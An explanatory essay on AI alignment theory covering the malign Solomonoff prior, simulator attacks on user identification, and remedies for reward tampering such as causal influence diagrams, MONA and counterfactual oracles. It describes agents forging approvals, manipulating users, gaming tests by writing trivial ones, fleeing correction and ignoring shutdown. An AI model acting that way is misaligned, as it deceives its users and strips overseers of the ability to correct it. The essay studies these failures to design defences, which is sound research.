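In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that simulators could influence an ideal predictor even if the predictor wasn't in a simulation. His argument concerns the *Solomonoff prior*, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the predictor's observations, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The prior is *malign* if agents inside some of those programs can manipulate its predictions.

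An ordinary hypothesis about what the assistant's camera sees has to include the laws of physics and a way to pick out this camera in the universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws take 1,000 bits to describe and picking out the camera takes 300. Suppose also that another universe takes 1,050 bits to describe, and its inhabitants simulate AIs that are about to make important decisions. They put the results somewhere easy to find, so picking out the assistant's observations takes only 200 bits. The simulation hypothesis then takes 1,250 bits in total, compared with 1,300 for the ordinary one, so it gets 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the weight.

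Both hypotheses predict the same images until the important decision. After that, under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators can make anything happen, and the person who looks like Alice may turn out to be working for them. An assistant that believed this hypothesis would serve the simulators, even if it was really in an office with Alice.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument and replies to several objections. It needs roughly five premises:

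- a short program can describe a universe where intelligent life evolves;
- some of that life wants influence in other universes and will spend computing power to get it;
- it can work out who uses the prior for important decisions, and what they observe;
- it can control the part of its own universe that the program outputs;
- the simulations together carry at least a substantial share of the weight.

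Xu supports the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading out the results might take 16 bytes to specify. Even 1,000 bytes would be far fewer than the million or so he thinks an AI would have observed before an important decision. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody has found one that produces intelligence. Cole Wyeth adds in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that life would have to evolve fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a very late time.

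The second premise requires an unusual ambition. Wyeth suspects that caring so much about other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. Xu replies that a single simple universe whose inhabitants have this ambition could be enough. If a hundred equally influential civilisations wanted different things, each could intervene in 1 per cent of cases, so they wouldn't have to cancel each other out.

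In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the writer nostalgebraist disputes the third premise. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so the simulators can't simulate anyone who uses it, even though they can influence it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to simulate whole universes is extremely slow, so the simulators couldn't influence the approximation.

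One commenter replied that an adviser can guess how a government chooses between ten experts without simulating the government. Another agreed with the criticism but thought it showed that the hypothetical was confused, since nobody had explained how the AI came to have an uncomputable prior. The first reply shows that influence doesn't require a full simulation, but not that the simulators could predict one particular AI's observations well enough to compete with the ordinary hypothesis.

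As for the fourth premise, inhabitants of a universe can't see which part of it a program outputs. Xu suggests that they could send their message through the places that are simplest to specify, such as squares that were on at the start of the Game of Life. But in some programming languages, a program that flipped every bit of the message would be just as short, so they couldn't know what they were sending.

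Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, defends the fifth premise by counting simulations. If the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours and they run a trillion simulations of our world, each simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the real world, so together they have a trillion times its weight. Even if only one civilisation in a million ran such simulations, the simulations would still outweigh the real world by a million to one. Adlam's argument doesn't settle this case, because it concerns duplicates within one possible world, and many of the prior's hypotheses describe different worlds.

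Wyeth answers that the simulation hypotheses become less probable whenever an important moment passes and nobody intervenes. Wei Dai thinks the simulators could avoid this by abandoning old simulations and starting new ones from the latest untouched point in history. Wyeth still expects an AI to learn that nobody will intervene, though this may take many years. He finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

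### Whether the problem is only about one strange prior

In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argued that the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such an AI has to explain why it sees through this camera and not from inside a star, and "somebody is simulating this AI" is a simple explanation. PreDCA's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, which is meant to remove the simulation hypothesis's advantage. Wyeth came to accept a similar diagnosis, that the Solomonoff prior goes wrong because it doesn't account for the predictor running on a computer inside the world it predicts.

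David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, counts simulations instead of using the prior. In his example, people ask a truthful AI whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. The people would probably win the war. But the AI reasons that such moments are easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens'. The simulators would show it an approving president if the people gave in. The AI therefore predicts approval for giving in, and the people follow its advice in the real world, where nobody has interfered with the president.

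Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much the decision matters there. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated AIs for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much. The real case then counts 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together. This works if the AI already knows what matters, but Alice's assistant is still trying to find out whose values to use. A hypothesis with a false user also comes with false values, and the simulation could matter most according to those values. Leake and Persson considered a related change to QACI, in which the AI would notice that it could affect very little from inside a hijacked simulation, but they weren't sure it would help.

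### Soto and Kosoy on simulators in the loop

PreDCA identifies the user as the one agent in a short loop of influence with the AI. In 2022, Martín Soto, who had written a critique of the proposal, asked Kosoy whether a simulator could enter that loop. A simulator could read the AI's output before the simulated Alice did, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and respond by making microscopic changes to what the AI observed. It might then appear more tightly coupled to the AI than she was.

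Kosoy replied that the AI would count every agent whose loop falls within a fixed threshold as a user, rather than choosing the agent with the tightest loop. Suppose the threshold is ten seconds, Alice's loop takes five seconds and the simulator's takes one. The hypothesis then has two users, so the AI discards it.

Soto then asked whether the simulator could push Alice outside the threshold and be the only one left inside it. Kosoy thought not, because a simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including Alice's replies to its messages. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of Alice's brain, so a simulator could use the unknown details to delay her slightly. Kosoy answered that a slight delay, perhaps from five seconds to six in the example, would still leave her within the threshold.

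She was more worried about a simulation of Alice that produced convincing replies but was too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only agent involved, and the AI would accept it as the user. Kosoy suggested letting crudely simulated agents count as possible users, so that the hypothesis would again have two possible users. Alternatively, anything that imitated Alice well enough might have to be an agent with similar goals, in which case the problem would disappear. The exchange ended without settling this, which she said probably required more of the mathematics.

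Soto also doubted that any procedure could exclude every attack, given how many there might be. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where some protocols resist every possible attack if their assumptions hold, and hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem. One candidate for the theorem is a conjecture that the AI and its user would reach compatible beliefs if they shared a universe, could each see what the other saw, and started from similar assumptions. Alice should then believe in any simulation the AI believed in, and she would still be the user within it. But the conjecture may also require the two to have similar utility functions, which could make it circular, since the AI uses these beliefs to infer Alice's utility function.

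### Looking only before the first AI

QACI requires the question and answer to come before the AI, so that the AI can't plant decoys of its own. Leake proposed enforcing this by finding the first instance of the AI and considering only questions and answers from before it.

This assumes that the AI can find its own first instance. If engineers had run the same program in a test a year before Alice received her question, the filter would exclude the real question. "First" is also only defined within a single history, so Leake preferred hypotheses that each describe one world over a single program that runs all possible worlds. The filter doesn't exclude decoys that someone else made earlier, and a simulator could put a false question in its world's past, before the first AI there.

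Leake and Persson's later version favours the closest match in time, so that an attacker can't succeed merely by planting copies elsewhere in history. It also includes a signature on the answer, which adds protection only if the AI can't forge it. They therefore need a calculation that people can carry out but the AI can't, however clever it is. They suggest one that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers.

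### When the copies are people

A detailed enough copy of Alice might be a person, unlike the decoys discussed so far. In a story by Wei Dai, Dr Evil's rivals are about to switch on an AI that will give equal weight to what every human would want after further reflection. Dr Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads of himself, but nearly identical files compress well, so he fits in a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience so that it will count separately. If there are eight billion other people, their combined share of the weight falls to about 0.8 per cent.

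The copies exist before the AI, so a cut-off at the AI's creation doesn't exclude them. An earlier cut-off would, but Wei Dai asked why a census from 2000 would be fairer than one from 1900, since some groups grew faster than others between those years. Other readers proposed grouping similar minds together or weighting people by their hours of unique experience. One suggested counting every possible human mind, whether or not it exists. Wei Dai objected that this requires a definition of "human", and that whoever chose the typical human at the centre of that definition could choose the result.

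Another reader thought the AI would be right to serve the copies, because a trillion conscious beings would have most of the interests at stake. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes the conflict behind this disagreement. Utilitarianism seems to give each additional copy full value, yet many people feel that another identical copy adds less than a new person would. Wei Dai meant the story as evidence against adding up everyone's preferences.

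Alice's assistant avoids most of this because it serves one person. Her upload, like her colleague Ben, can have interests that the assistant should respect without having any authority over it. An AI that serves a family or a company needs a rule for allocating votes. If copies share the original's single vote, there is no incentive to make them, since a trillion Dr Evils would have no more influence than one. But this rule would give Alice and her upload half a vote each even if the upload has spent twenty years in another city and has her own friends and opinions.

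## Removing the incentive to tamper with the input channel

Even if Alice's assistant can tell her from every copy, it may still gain by interfering with whatever lies between her and its reward. Her engineer could encrypt the log and lock the server room, but in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna), Everitt and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences of this kind. They look instead for objectives under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering, however capable it became.

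### Drawing the diagram

A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows. The engineer draws one for Alice's assistant, with a square for each decision the assistant makes, a diamond for each quantity it is trying to maximise, and a circle for everything else that matters, such as the letter and the log. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A dotted arrow runs into a square from something the assistant knows when it makes that decision. The arrows must not form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

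For a single draft, leaving out the keyboard and the network, two routes lead from the decision to the reward:

- decision → letter → Alice's opinion → log → reward
- decision → log → reward

The shorter route exists because the assistant is able to write in the log.

A *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows forwards. Influencing a node can be a means to reward only if the node lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved this for diagrams with one decision. They imagine that the decision could affect some node X, and anything else only through X. If that would change the reward an optimal agent expects, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X.

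The letter, Alice's opinion and the log all lie on a path from the assistant's decision to the reward, so the assistant may have an incentive to influence any of them. Alice's childhood affects her opinion of the letter, but it isn't on such a path because no arrow leads to it from the decision. The temperature of the server room isn't on one either. The assistant's computing warms the room, but no arrow leads from the temperature to the reward.

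When the assistant makes several decisions, a path from one decision to its reward can also run through later ones. Suppose it can mend Alice's broken microphone. This affects its reward only by helping it hear her better and then choose better. Everitt and Hutter don't count this as tampering, because when the only path to reward runs through an agent's later decisions, the agent can gain only by making its information more useful.

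The rule can show that there is no incentive, but it can't prove that there is one. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, without specifying how much or whether the effect is positive or negative. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without a path, but when there is a path, some choices create it and others don't. For example, a training program might give the largest possible reward whatever the log contains. The engineer could still draw an arrow from the log to the reward, but the assistant would gain nothing by forging an entry.

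A real incentive also doesn't show what a particular assistant is trying to do. *Agent Incentives* is about optimal policies, and a trained AI may be far from optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intentions, which depend on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Accidents can also happen without an incentive. For example, the assistant's notifications could keep Alice awake even if her sleep made no difference to its reward.

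### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's main example is a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its user wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. Two other squares store the agent's reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. At each step the reward is:

R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

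The parameters start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent can reverse the sign of either one by standing on its square. If the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Once the agent has reversed the rock parameter, the same goal area is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The most rewarding strategy is therefore to reverse the rock parameter and fill the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. The designers meant the agent's decisions to affect its reward through the rocks and diamonds, but those decisions can also affect the reward through the parameters.

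This is *reward function tampering*, because the agent changes the rule that turns events into rewards. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the rule unchanged but falsifies the information it receives, for example by taping a photograph over a camera. In Alice's case, the rule gives 1 for "approved" and 0 for "rejected". Her assistant would tamper with the reward function if it edited the training program to give 1 for "rejected", and with the input if it forged a line in the log.

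Both differ from *reward gaming*, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the rule without changing anything. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points, instead of trying to win the race. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses causal diagrams against reward gaming too. It tries to remove the arrow from irrelevant features, such as the length of a response, to a learned reward.

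Function and input are harder to separate when the function is learned. If Alice's engineer trains a model of her tastes on her approvals, a forged approval changes the model and so changes the function. Everitt and Hutter call this *feedback tampering*, and an AI can do it by manipulating the person as well as by altering the log. In one of their examples, a robot that can collect rocks more easily tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, and then asks what the user would like.

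### Asking the fool

An appendix to their paper gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. An expert, who always tells the truth, has just told the agent that the user wants diamonds. The agent has two actions left. Trying to collect a rock always succeeds, while trying to collect a diamond succeeds one time in four. The agent can also ask a fool, who always answers "rock". A collected item earns 1 if it matches the latest answer the agent has received.

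Two attempts at a diamond are worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool earns nothing, but a rock is certain to earn 1 afterwards. The agent's choice depends on how it scores these plans.

| How the agent scores a plan | Try for a diamond twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|
| By the latest answer when it collects the item | 0.5 | 1 |
| By the answer it has now | 0.5 | 0 |
| By what the user wants, with answers as evidence | 0.5 | 0 |

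An ordinary reinforcement learning agent scores plans by the latest answer, so it asks the fool and brings a rock to someone who wanted diamonds. Either of the other scoring methods would prevent this.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that uses the answer it has now is an example of *current-reward-function optimisation*. It predicts the future under each plan, then scores that future with the reward function it has today. If t is the present step, k is a later one and Sₖ is the state of the world at that step, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

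- ordinary agent: the sum of R(Sₖ; Θₖ)
- current-reward-function agent: the sum of R(Sₖ; Θₜ)

Replacing Θₖ with Θₜ removes the arrow that runs from the future parameters to the reward. In the gridworld, a plan to reverse the rock parameter and bring in two rocks and a diamond now scores −1, because the current function still penalizes rocks. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this method for programs that can rewrite their own code. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 paper in which Everitt and others proved that such agents can safely modify themselves if they judge the future by their current utility function.

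The method assumes that the agent can compute what reward its reward function would give for any state without going there. This is often feasible, since the function is usually a computer program. But an agent that learns from experience to predict its own rewards doesn't meet this assumption. After stepping on the rock parameter by accident a few times, it would correctly predict that doing so leads to high rewards and start doing it on purpose.

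The agent still has a less obvious incentive to keep its current function unchanged. Its later decisions will follow whatever function it has by then, and those decisions affect the rocks and diamonds that today's function values. The agent therefore has reason to resist changes by its user as well as by vandals. Everitt and Hutter describe a version of the gridworld in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. The agent runs away from both. Once one of them catches it and changes its parameters, it flees only from the other.

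Designers can remove this path by making the agent plan as if all its later decisions would follow today's function. That assumption is false, but it leaves the agent with no reason to run away from anyone. It also leaves the agent with no reason to keep itself correctable. The agent would walk across the parameter squares if they lay on the shortest route, and it wouldn't repair a broken keyboard so that its user could keep correcting it. Everitt and Hutter describe how it could start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it predicts that its user will want no more after the first million diamonds, because today's function assigns value to every diamond.

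Stuart Armstrong's *indifference* methods remove the incentive to resist correction by compensating the assistant for any reward it would lose by being corrected. Suppose the assistant expects a total reward of 10 if Alice leaves its instructions alone and 6 if she changes them. If it receives an extra 4 whenever she changes them, it gains nothing by preventing the change or by provoking it. These methods have a similar weakness, which Armstrong and his co-authors recognised in the report on corrigibility. An assistant that doesn't care whether Alice presses its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working.

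### Learning that the agent can't influence

An agent can also treat its reward as depending directly on what the user wants, a quantity Θ\* that it never observes, and use the user's answers only as evidence about Θ\*. This approach, called *uninfluenceable learning*, removes the arrow from the feedback to the reward. Feedback still affects the agent's later decisions, so the agent gains from making it as informative as possible. Assistance games have this structure. In 2011, Daniel Dewey had proposed a similar agent, which has a pool of possible utility functions and weights each one by its probability given everything the agent has observed.

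Such an agent can't plan to talk itself into a convenient belief. If it updates its probabilities correctly, then for any plan:

average probability of Θ\* after the feedback = probability of Θ\* before it

Suppose the agent hasn't yet heard from the expert and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the user wants rocks. Asking the expert will move this probability to 0 or 100 per cent with equal chance, so the average is still 50. Asking the fool will leave it at 50, since the fool would have said "rock" in either case. The agent may learn that the user wants rocks, but it can't make that conclusion more likely on average by choosing whom to ask.

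All this depends on the agent knowing how likely each answer is, given what the user wants and the situation in which the user answers. The agent can't learn these probabilities from its data, because it never sees what the user wants and so can't check the answers against it. The designers therefore have to supply them. If they wrongly describe the fool as truthful, the agent will be certain after talking to the fool that the user wants rocks.

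Alice's engineer would have to specify how likely the log is to contain "approved" when Alice likes the letter, when a thief has her keyboard, when the assistant has written the line itself, and when the assistant has spent an hour persuading her. The engineer can easily estimate the probabilities for a faulty keyboard by testing it, but the effect of an hour's persuasion is much harder to estimate, and the assistant may learn to be more persuasive than anyone the engineer has studied.

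Uninfluenceable learning seems better than indifference while the agent is still learning, because the agent then has a reason to keep listening to its user. That reason disappears once the agent is confident. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an agent may ignore an instruction to shut down if its programmers make a mistake in its model of the user. Kosoy's PreDCA has the same risk.

### Computing reward from the world model

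Judging the future by today's reward function doesn't help if that function depends only on images. If it gives 1 for an image of a diamond today, it also gives 1 for a fake image of one tomorrow. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated the danger with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent decide what it observes. They argued that agents would use the box if they sought reward, sought a particular observation, or tried to predict their observations correctly. They argued that an agent seeking knowledge would not, because it could learn nothing about the world from the box.

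Designers can respond by calculating the reward from the agent's estimate of the world instead of from its observations, an approach Bill Hibbard introduced with model-based utility functions. This removes the arrow from the observations to the reward. The agent still uses its camera to find out where the diamonds are, but its model predicts that a photograph over the lens would put no diamonds in the goal area, so the photograph would add no reward.

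Everitt and Hutter explain why it is harder to keep the observations and judge them by how the camera works today than to judge states by today's reward function. The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so designers can give the agent a copy. The process by which the world produces an image is far more complicated, and nobody has a copy of it.

Model-based reward makes its own demanding assumption that the designers can find the part of the agent's model that represents diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds. This is the ontology identification problem again, and Alice's approval is harder to locate in the model than diamonds are.

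Although their agents' reward depends on what the agents believe, Everitt and Hutter argue that the agents would have no incentive to tamper with their own beliefs (*belief tampering*), because they score today's decision by what they believe today. Suppose Alice's assistant could erase its record that she rejected draft 13, then send the letter and believe that she was pleased. An assistant that maximised its future confidence in Alice's contentment would have an incentive to do this. An assistant of Everitt and Hutter's kind knows now that erasing the record wouldn't make Alice want the letter sent. In the diagram, its memory affects its reward only through its own later decisions, so it does best to keep that memory accurate.

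A related failure occurs in practice when one part of a system makes plans and another predicts their results. The planner may find plans that appear to work only because the predictions are wrong. Everitt and Hutter expect this to make an agent ineffective, not dangerous. That is reasonable if the errors are spread over everything the agent tries to do, but less reassuring if the model predicts the behavior of servers and locks accurately and is wrong mainly about what Alice thinks.

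An agent that judges plans by its current utility function won't seize its own reward signal. But if that function refers to a human's values, the agent can still change the human. Demski has described this remaining difficulty as finding a *stable pointer* to what people value.

### Ignoring effects that run through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses the incentive to tamper by marking some parts of the world as *delicate*. It is hard to specify how a delicate thing, such as a person's political beliefs, ought to be, and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. The agent maximises only the effects of its actions on reward that don't pass through anything delicate. To calculate these effects, it replaces the delicate thing's predicted value with the value it would have if the agent took some default action.

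In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The new agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, and it goes the long way round. It still responds to changes in the person's position. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes that as its new starting point and uses the short path.

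Several earlier remedies are special cases of this approach. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval use what would have happened after different actions.

The method also applies to Alice's case of the trivial drafts, in which the assistant wore her down until she asked it to stop showing her letters. If the engineer marks her willingness to check letters as delicate, the assistant scores each plan as if that willingness had followed its default course, so it gains nothing by wearing her down. It might still do so by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users gradually came to prefer whatever it showed them.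 The method slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations changed the users' preferences somewhat, so removing the incentive couldn't prevent the change.

The engineer also has to divide Alice's mind into delicate and non-delicate parts. If all her opinions are delicate, the assistant gets no reward for writing a better letter, because the letter affects the reward through her opinion of it. So the engineer has to treat her willingness to check the letter as delicate but not her opinion of it, even though each affects the other. For example, she may check less carefully because the last ten letters were good.

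### Cutting the path to later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that removes the arrows from a decision to all later rewards. The method adjusts each action according to its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. The paper uses the path rule to prove that each decision then has a control incentive only on the state, reward and approval at its own step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates incentives at every later step.

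One experiment used a gridworld where an agent could block a camera and then get credit twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that any code could pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward, which made it seem less capable, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

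MONA doesn't prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. It would remove the benefit of disabling a security check on Monday to forge approvals on Friday, but not the benefit of a single action that forges an approval and earns the reward for it. The agent also has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. And it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't understand, which is one reason Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

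### The node labelled "user"

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes work by other researchers that extends the diagrams to several agents and uses them to define honesty, deception and manipulation. A person still has to choose the nodes in these extensions. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent must be able to recognise which changes come from its user if it is to accept corrections and also protect itself from accidents and attackers. Their diagrams can represent the distinction between the user's changes and other changes, but a person has to make that distinction first.

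Suppose Alice's engineer draws decision → user → reward, where "user" covers everything from Alice's brain to the log. By the path rule, the assistant may have an incentive to influence the user. It could do this by pleasing her with a good letter, which is how it is supposed to earn its reward, or by forging a log entry. Both change something inside the same node, so they look the same in the diagram. Separate nodes for her brain, her keystrokes and the log would show the difference. The engineer would then have to decide which of them the remedy should protect, and each remedy fails in a different way if that choice is wrong.

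| Remedy | What the engineer has to identify | A possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | What today's function should value | The log | A plan to forge tomorrow's entry scores 1 today |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Whose wishes Θ\* describes | Whoever controls Alice's account | The assistant learns what a thief wants |
| Reward from the world model | The part of the model that represents Alice's approval | The part that represents the log | The assistant earns 1 for correctly believing that a forged entry reads "approved" |
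| Path-specific objective | Which things are delicate | The log but not Alice | Wearing Alice down still pays |
| MONA | Who the overseer is | Whoever sends the approval | Impersonating the overseer pays at once |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires knowing what causes what, but reply that designers often do, because many of the causal links follow from their own design choices. This is a fair answer for the log and the training program, which the engineer installed, but not for Alice, whom nobody designed. Farquhar and colleagues' paper on path-specific objectives lists defining the nodes among the obstacles to using the method, since in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality". Kenton and colleagues' algorithm doesn't remove this obstacle. If the engineer leaves Alice out of the model, the algorithm can misidentify the keystrokes as the decision-maker,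 and every remedy in the table could then protect a keyboard instead of Alice.

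## Using predicted or counterfactual approval in place of a live human

As long as the assistant's reward depends on what Alice types, it can gain by changing Alice. A designer can instead base the reward on an answer she never gives, so that the assistant can't influence it. The assistant might predict what she would say about draft 14 if someone asked her now, what she would have said if it had left her alone, or what she would say after long reflection. "What Alice would want" could mean any of these, but each answer would come from a different process.

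| Question | Process consulted | If Alice changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| What would she say if asked now? | A model of the present Alice, fitted to her past answers | The answer changes once the model learns of it |
| What would she have said if the AI hadn't acted? | Alice in a history that didn't happen, or the real Alice on rare occasions when nobody reads the AI's output | It counts only if she would have changed her mind anyway |
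| What would she say after long reflection? | An imaginary Alice with far more time, knowledge and computing power | It counts only as evidence of where reflection would lead her |

### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano describes an AI called Arthur and its overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything or be present when Arthur acts.

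An agent that maximises the ratings it actually receives has a reason to manipulate its overseer. *Agents over Cartesian world models* gives the example of an agent that persuades a human it is conscious and deserves reward. A commenter asked why an agent would do this if it takes whichever action the human would rate most highly. The answer depends partly on whether a long, moving speech counts as one action. If the agent chooses one word at a time, the human has to judge each word by where the speech is heading.

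The predicted rating is the one Alice would give before a plan has had any effect on her. Suppose her assistant considers sending her trivial drafts until she hates checking them. She would presumably rate this plan close to 0. Once worn down, she would approve of it, but that later approval doesn't count.

Christiano also has Hugh rate actions instead of outcomes. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, which could require a judge who can assess the whole future of the universe. *Abstract approval-direction* depends only on how good the operator would consider an action upon reflection. The drawback is that Arthur plays the chess moves Hugh thinks are good, even when Arthur could find better ones. Christiano replies that the imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, along with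 computers and assistants. Hugh can also rate very small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of well-judged small steps could add up to better chess than Hugh's own.

How Hugh would assign ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur gives a bridge a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, 1 to a necessary one and 0 to a collapse, the detour has an expected rating of about 0.995, slightly higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur takes the detour.

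Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly and someone would notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error. This seems right for a lazy Hugh, but less so when Arthur learns the ratings from examples. Arthur then predicts the number that somebody will later enter in a database, so "the human" once again refers to a record. Christiano points out that someone other than Hugh might enter the numbers, and that Arthur could begin to act on forged ratings as soon as he expected them. In the worst case, Arthur's changed behaviour would itself give the forger access to the database.

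Christiano is also unsure whether anyone can build a capable Arthur without internal goals. Arthur might run a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh, and predicting Hugh is already a small goal. Christiano suggests that Arthur should instead run it because Hugh would rate running it highly. He thinks the most important question for further work is probably whether this is realistic.

### Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

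A prediction of what Alice would say can change what she says. If Alice's *oracle* (an AI that only answers questions) predicts that she will approve draft 14 and adds a persuasive argument for doing so, she may approve it because of the argument. The prediction would then be scored as fully accurate.

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, which he and Xavier O'Rorke described in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), gets no reward for using its answer to influence the person whose judgement it predicts. Suppose it predicts how Alice will judge a draft. After it writes its answer, a random device decides whether she sees it. Usually she reads the answer, and the oracle scores zero whatever she does. Occasionally a machine erases the answer unread, Alice judges the draft by herself, and the oracle is scored on how well it predicted her judgement.

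Suppose the probability of erasure is 1 per cent, and Alice would approve the draft 85 per cent of the time if she hadn't read the answer. The oracle gives a probability p that she will approve. Its score is 1 − (1 − p)² if she approves and 1 − p² if she doesn't, which rewards honest probabilities. It can give 85 per cent with no argument, which we assume has no effect on her, or 100 per cent with an argument that always persuades her to approve.

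| Expected score | "85 per cent" | "100 per cent", with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| In an episode when she reads the answer | 0.8725 | 1 |
| In an episode when nobody reads it | 0.8725 | 0.85 |
| Overall, if every episode counts | 0.8725 | 0.9985 |
| Overall, if only unread episodes count | 0.008725 | 0.0085 |

An ordinary oracle scores higher by persuading its reader, but a counterfactual oracle scores higher by giving the honest number, because it is scored only when no one reads its answer, and an unread argument has no effect. The difference in score is tiny, but the designer can enlarge it by multiplying all the scores by 100, which doesn't change which answer scores highest.

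The living Alice still judges answers in this scheme, but she scores only about ten in every 1,000, and there is a 37 per cent chance that she scores none of the first 100. Wei Dai pointed out in 2019 that the scheme amounts to supervised learning, the standard method of training on labelled examples, with the examples chosen at random while the system is in use.

The oracle must also optimize only its score on the present question. If it also optimized Tuesday's score, it could use an answer that Alice reads on Monday to turn her into someone who approves everything, which would make her very easy to predict. It must be unable to find out beforehand whether the machine will erase an answer, or to save erased answers for someone else to read. Alice also has to manage without an answer one time in a hundred. That is tolerable for letters, but not for a question such as whether to evacuate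 a building, where people could die because an answer went unread.

### Feedback under a safe policy

Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent can manipulate its user's feedback, or prevent the user from giving any while it exploits a mistake in its reward function. With a *counterfactual reward model*, the agent gains nothing from either, because the model learns from the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent's actual actions can't alter that feedback, so the causal diagram has no path from those actions through the feedback to the reward.

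Alice's engineer might choose "show Alice every draft and send nothing without her approval" as the safe policy. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to send 100 letters without showing them to her. Each letter sent this way earns 1 if she says in her feedback that she wants letters sent unseen, and −1 if she says she doesn't. Showing her the letters earns 0. She is 90 per cent likely to ask for unseen letters if the assistant first pesters her with trivial drafts, but only 5 per cent likely to under the safe policy.

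With her actual feedback, pestering her and then sending the letters has an expected reward of 90 − 10 = 80. With her counterfactual feedback, the expected reward is 5 − 95 = −90, so the assistant shows her the letters.

Uninfluenceable learning, described in the previous section, requires the designer to specify how Alice's answers depend on her wishes. A counterfactual reward model can take her answers at face value, but somebody has to work out what those answers would have been. The model also keeps any errors that would have occurred anyway, so the answer of the fool who always says "rock" counts if he would have reached a robot that stood still.

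The safe policy limits what the assistant can learn. An assistant that only wrote to the landlord would receive no feedback about letters to Alice's sister, so an engineer should choose a policy that is safe but asks many questions. The imagined history also diverges from the real one over time. After a month, Alice's life without the assistant's interference would probably look much the same. After ten years, she might have moved house, changed jobs or bought another assistant, and nobody could confidently say what she would have typed.

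### Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity

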